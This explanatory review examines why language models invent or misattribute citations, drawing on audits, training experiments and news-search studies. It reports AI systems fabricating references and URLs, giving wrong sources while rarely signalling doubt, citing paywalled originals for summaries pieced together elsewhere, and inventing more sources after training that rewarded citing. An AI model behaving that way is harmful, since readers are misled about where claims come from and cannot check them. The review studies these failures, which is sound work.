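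The two studies counted different things. The Lancet audit counted individual references identified as fake. It left out references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fakes it missed, as Practical Neurology notes. The larger estimate is a statistical excess, so it also includes any increase in ordinary errors. Both show a steep rise, but the true number for biomedicine could be well above the audit's count and below the larger estimate.

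It is also unclear how widely the problem has spread. Zhao and colleagues found that many papers contained a few invented references, while *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 invented references in 50 AI survey papers, all in four of the papers. The second study checked references more closely but had a much smaller sample.

Papers like these will end up in future training data. They are in a sense the opposite of claim-only text, because they appear to give evidence but have none. A model trained on one gets a claim that looks well sourced. Corrections are unlikely to help much, because few are made. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers flagged in the Lancet audit remained uncorrected.

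### Which papers and authors models favour

Even when models cite real papers, they favour some over others. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models preferred papers that had many citations, were more recent, had shorter titles and came from prestigious journals or conferences. Pretraining may explain the first preference, because a paper with 10,000 citations appears in far more reference lists than one with ten, so a model has many more chances to learn it. The preference for recent papers is harder to explain this way, since older papers have had more time to collect citations.

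Invented references show a similar bias. Zhao and colleagues matched some of the authors in invented references to real people, who had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the authors in comparable real references. We would expect this if models fill the author position with names common in the field.

Frequency in the training text may not be the whole cause, because models also cite unevenly when the prompt supplies the papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), each prompt included 30 papers drawn at random from a set of 120, and the model chose which to cite. Across 53 prompts that experts also completed, each paper appeared about 13 times. Every model gave an outsized share of its citations to a small group of papers and never cited some of the others. If a model had picked 10 of the 30 papers at random each time, the chance of it never citing a given paper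 in 13 appearances would have been about 0.5%.

The experts showed no comparable effect. But if several people shared the prompts, their different preferences would have spread the citations out, while each model had the same preferences across all the prompts. The experiment also measured how concentrated the citations were, so the papers the models cited most were not necessarily already famous.

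### Training a model to name its sources

The most direct way to test whether missing attribution causes these failures is to put the attribution back and see whether models learn to cite. Two studies have tried this, and they are the closest experiments so far, though neither restored the links that web pages contain.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) further pretrained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Every fact appeared in only one document, and each document had an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then trained the model to answer questions and name the source document, using examples from half of the documents, and tested it on questions about the other half.

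How well the model cited its sources depended greatly on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end of the document, the model could answer questions but was poor at naming the source. When it appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers, or about 42% of all questions. The researchers' explanation is that one identifier at the end teaches the model to connect it with the whole document, whereas a question is about a single fact. A model trained with one identifier at the end could also learn to cite if, after answering, it recited the rest of the document before naming the source.

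Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer, and the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. With only one copy, it didn't learn to connect facts to documents well enough to cite them.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real text. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on Wikipedia articles, Common Crawl pages, scientific papers and a set of newly invented documents. The simpler method, *passive indexing*, adds the document's title after each passage. *Active indexing* also adds two kinds of synthetic examples: questions about a named document's contents, and answers that combine facts from several documents and cite each by title. They then gave all the models the same kind of training in answering with citations.

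The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's citation precision, the percentage of its citations that were right. The first column is for a model that skipped the further pretraining.

| Source of the test questions | No further pretraining | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Common Crawl | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
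| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not tested |

Adding titles helped by only 1.5 to 4.1 points, and some of that may come from the extra training on the documents themselves. The scores in the first column are low except for Wikipedia's, probably because the title of a Wikipedia article is usually the name of its subject. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy on the scientific papers but cited none of them correctly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because the researchers limited the Qwen models to titles that existed and couldn't do the same for GPT-4.1.

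A further test on the invented documents compared identifying a document from its full text with identifying the source of a fact. Given the full text, the model with passive indexing produced the right title 27.0% of the time, and repeating the training raised this to 74.6%. But when the model had only a question and its own answer, its accuracy fell slightly with the extra training, from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, accuracy was 95.2% from the full text and 54.2% from the question and answer.

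Active indexing requires a lot of synthetic text. It added 2.75 billion tokens to a corpus of 390 million, and at least two-thirds of the citations in the main test were still wrong. Citations kept improving as the researchers added more synthetic text, up to the largest amount they tried, 16 times the size of the original corpus.

Given these results, keeping each page's title or address in the training text probably wouldn't be enough for models to cite well from memory. Gao and colleagues, for example, put web addresses before pages, which sped up training but didn't teach the model to cite. Models seem to need many examples of a fact, in varied wording, next to its source.

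A link in a blog post connects a claim to another document that supports it, so extraction removes text that is closer to active indexing than to passive indexing. Neither study tested this kind of link, so keeping them might still help. One could test this fairly by training one model on pages with their outgoing links and another on the same pages without them, then asking both for sources.

### Matching an answer to the training text

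Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and search its training data after it has answered. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. Many of these are stock phrases, so it ranks them by how often their tokens appear in the training data as a whole:

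score = frequency of token 1 × frequency of token 2 × … × frequency of the last token

A long stretch with unusual words gets a low score, and the tool keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each and puts the most relevant first. An answer of average length (about 450 tokens) takes under five seconds because the researchers sorted the training data in advance, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

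In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found pages with the same words. Liu and colleagues warn that such a match does not show that the page caused the answer or supports it. The model might have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages that word it differently. A teaser claiming that a supplement works matches the sentence "the supplement works" as well as a trial report does, or better if the report is worded more cautiously.

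The tool could still be useful for studying invented references. If a fake title appears word for word in the training data, the model may have copied it. If only fragments appear, such as the journal and some of the names, it probably put the reference together itself.

### Which pages persuade a model

When a model searches the web, it often finds pages that disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested which pages a model agrees with. They collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's *win rate* is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

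The researchers then edited the "yes" paragraphs. Adding a line at the top saying the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line added no information. Adding scientific references or more detail, or making the tone neutral, made no difference or lowered the win rate. Models that behave this way would favour an SEO page that repeats the words of the question over a careful report that uses different ones.

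These results call for caution, partly because the models date from 2023. Similarity between the question and the paragraph predicted the win rate for the other models but not for GPT-4, the strongest. An early Claude model wrote the added references, and many were probably fake, given how often models invent references. Ignoring them was therefore not necessarily bad judgement, although the models being tested had no way to check whether they were real.

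Incomplete evidence can also raise a model's confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), the increase from giving a model only part of the correct evidence was slight and followed a pattern similar to that for the full evidence. When the evidence was unreliable, the model's confidence did not properly reflect this. A model that retrieves only the opening of a paywalled article might therefore become more confident without the findings in the rest of it. However, the partial evidence in this study was accurate, and an article's opening may contain no evidence.

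*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses a measure that would suit a direct comparison. A model estimates the probability that a hypothesis is true, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene, and updates it as findings from earlier studies arrive one at a time. If a finding moves the estimate from p to q, its weight is

weight = log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p))

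Measured as a change in natural log-odds, moving from 50% to 80% gives a weight of 1.39, and moving from 80% to 90% gives 0.81. Researchers could give a model a press release's claim in separate runs, with and without its data. If the two weights were the same, the data would have made no difference.

### Whether search citations lead to the source

Models with search still invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems with search. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. A Gemini agent that writes long reports had the highest rate, 13.3%. A similar OpenAI agent had 3.5%, so long reports don't have to contain so many bad links.

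News is a harder test because many sites carry the same story. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT got 134 articles wrong but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the top three results.

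The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested AI assistants on more typical questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had a significant problem, and 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The assistants had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study.

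In *AI News Audit*, a Canadian study, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested whether newer models credit their sources. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with search switched on, about 140 articles published in February 2026. The answers linked to at least one Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. This second figure ranged from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. The audit didn't repeat the EBU's test, so it doesn't show whether the rate of sourcing errors has changed since 2025.

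### When the cited page has a paywall

A paywall doesn't usually stop a chatbot from covering a story. Bridgman and Owen found that the models covered the content of 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. In most cases, another site had a free version. In some cases, the models cited the paywalled address and reproduced long passages, so they had evidently obtained the text.

How chatbots obtain paywalled text probably depends on the type of paywall. In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, even though the publisher blocks its crawlers. CJR's later article on AI browsers lists National Geographic among the publishers with script-based paywalls. If it already had one at the time of the test, a crawler that ignored the block could have received the full text. Perplexity could also have found the passages quoted elsewhere.

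Tom's Guide's *AI chatbots are changing how we access paywalled news* reports that a chatbot that can't access an article may piece the story together from fragments on other sites, or guess at it from the headline and earlier coverage. It describes a June 2025 test in which chatbots accurately summarized paywalled stories in up to half of cases, most often when other sites had already discussed the article. Citing the original for a summary reconstructed this way is misleading because the information came from somewhere else, and a reader without a subscription can't check the summary against the original.

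Chatbots sometimes cite a copy of an article instead of the original. In an earlier Tow Center test published by CJR, ChatGPT linked to a plagiarised version of a New York Times article. Such a copy may at least contain the evidence that a teaser on the newspaper's own site leaves out.

### Which failures come from pretraining text

Pretraining text best explains the errors models make when they cite from memory. The invented co-authors, the errors on recent papers and the prominent names all match what is common or rare in that text. The indexing experiments also show that a model can learn a document thoroughly without connecting its facts to its title. But no study has shown that keeping the links on web pages would prevent these problems.

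Whether a model guesses at all depends more on post-training. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests for a biomedical reference and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, while each of the other 24 models declined fewer than 3%. Differences in web text seem unlikely to account for such a gap.

Later training may have made invented references more common in some models. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares 2025 and 2026 versions of Chinese models on research mathematics without internet access. The 2026 versions cited far more sources and invented more of them per answer. The researchers suspect that developers now reward models for citing pages they find with a search tool, and that the models keep citing when they don't have the tool. They have not tested this by changing the training.

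When Bridgman and Owen asked models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with search off, 92% of the answers that showed some knowledge of the story named no source. The models may have learned this habit from claim-only text, or they may have left sources out because the questions didn't ask for them. With search on, explicitly asking for sources raised the share of answers that named one to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude. At least in that setting, the models could name their sources but usually didn't by default.

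Pretraining text explains citation errors less well when models use search. Rao and colleagues gave three models, without further training, a tool that checks whether an address works and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whether a model links to a copied or syndicated article depends partly on what the search tool returns.

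Of the search failures, the preference for relevant pages over well-supported ones is the most likely to begin in pretraining, since a model could learn from web text that a good answer repeats the words of the question. But Wan and colleagues tested only post-trained models. Testing the base models in the same way would help show where the preference comes from.
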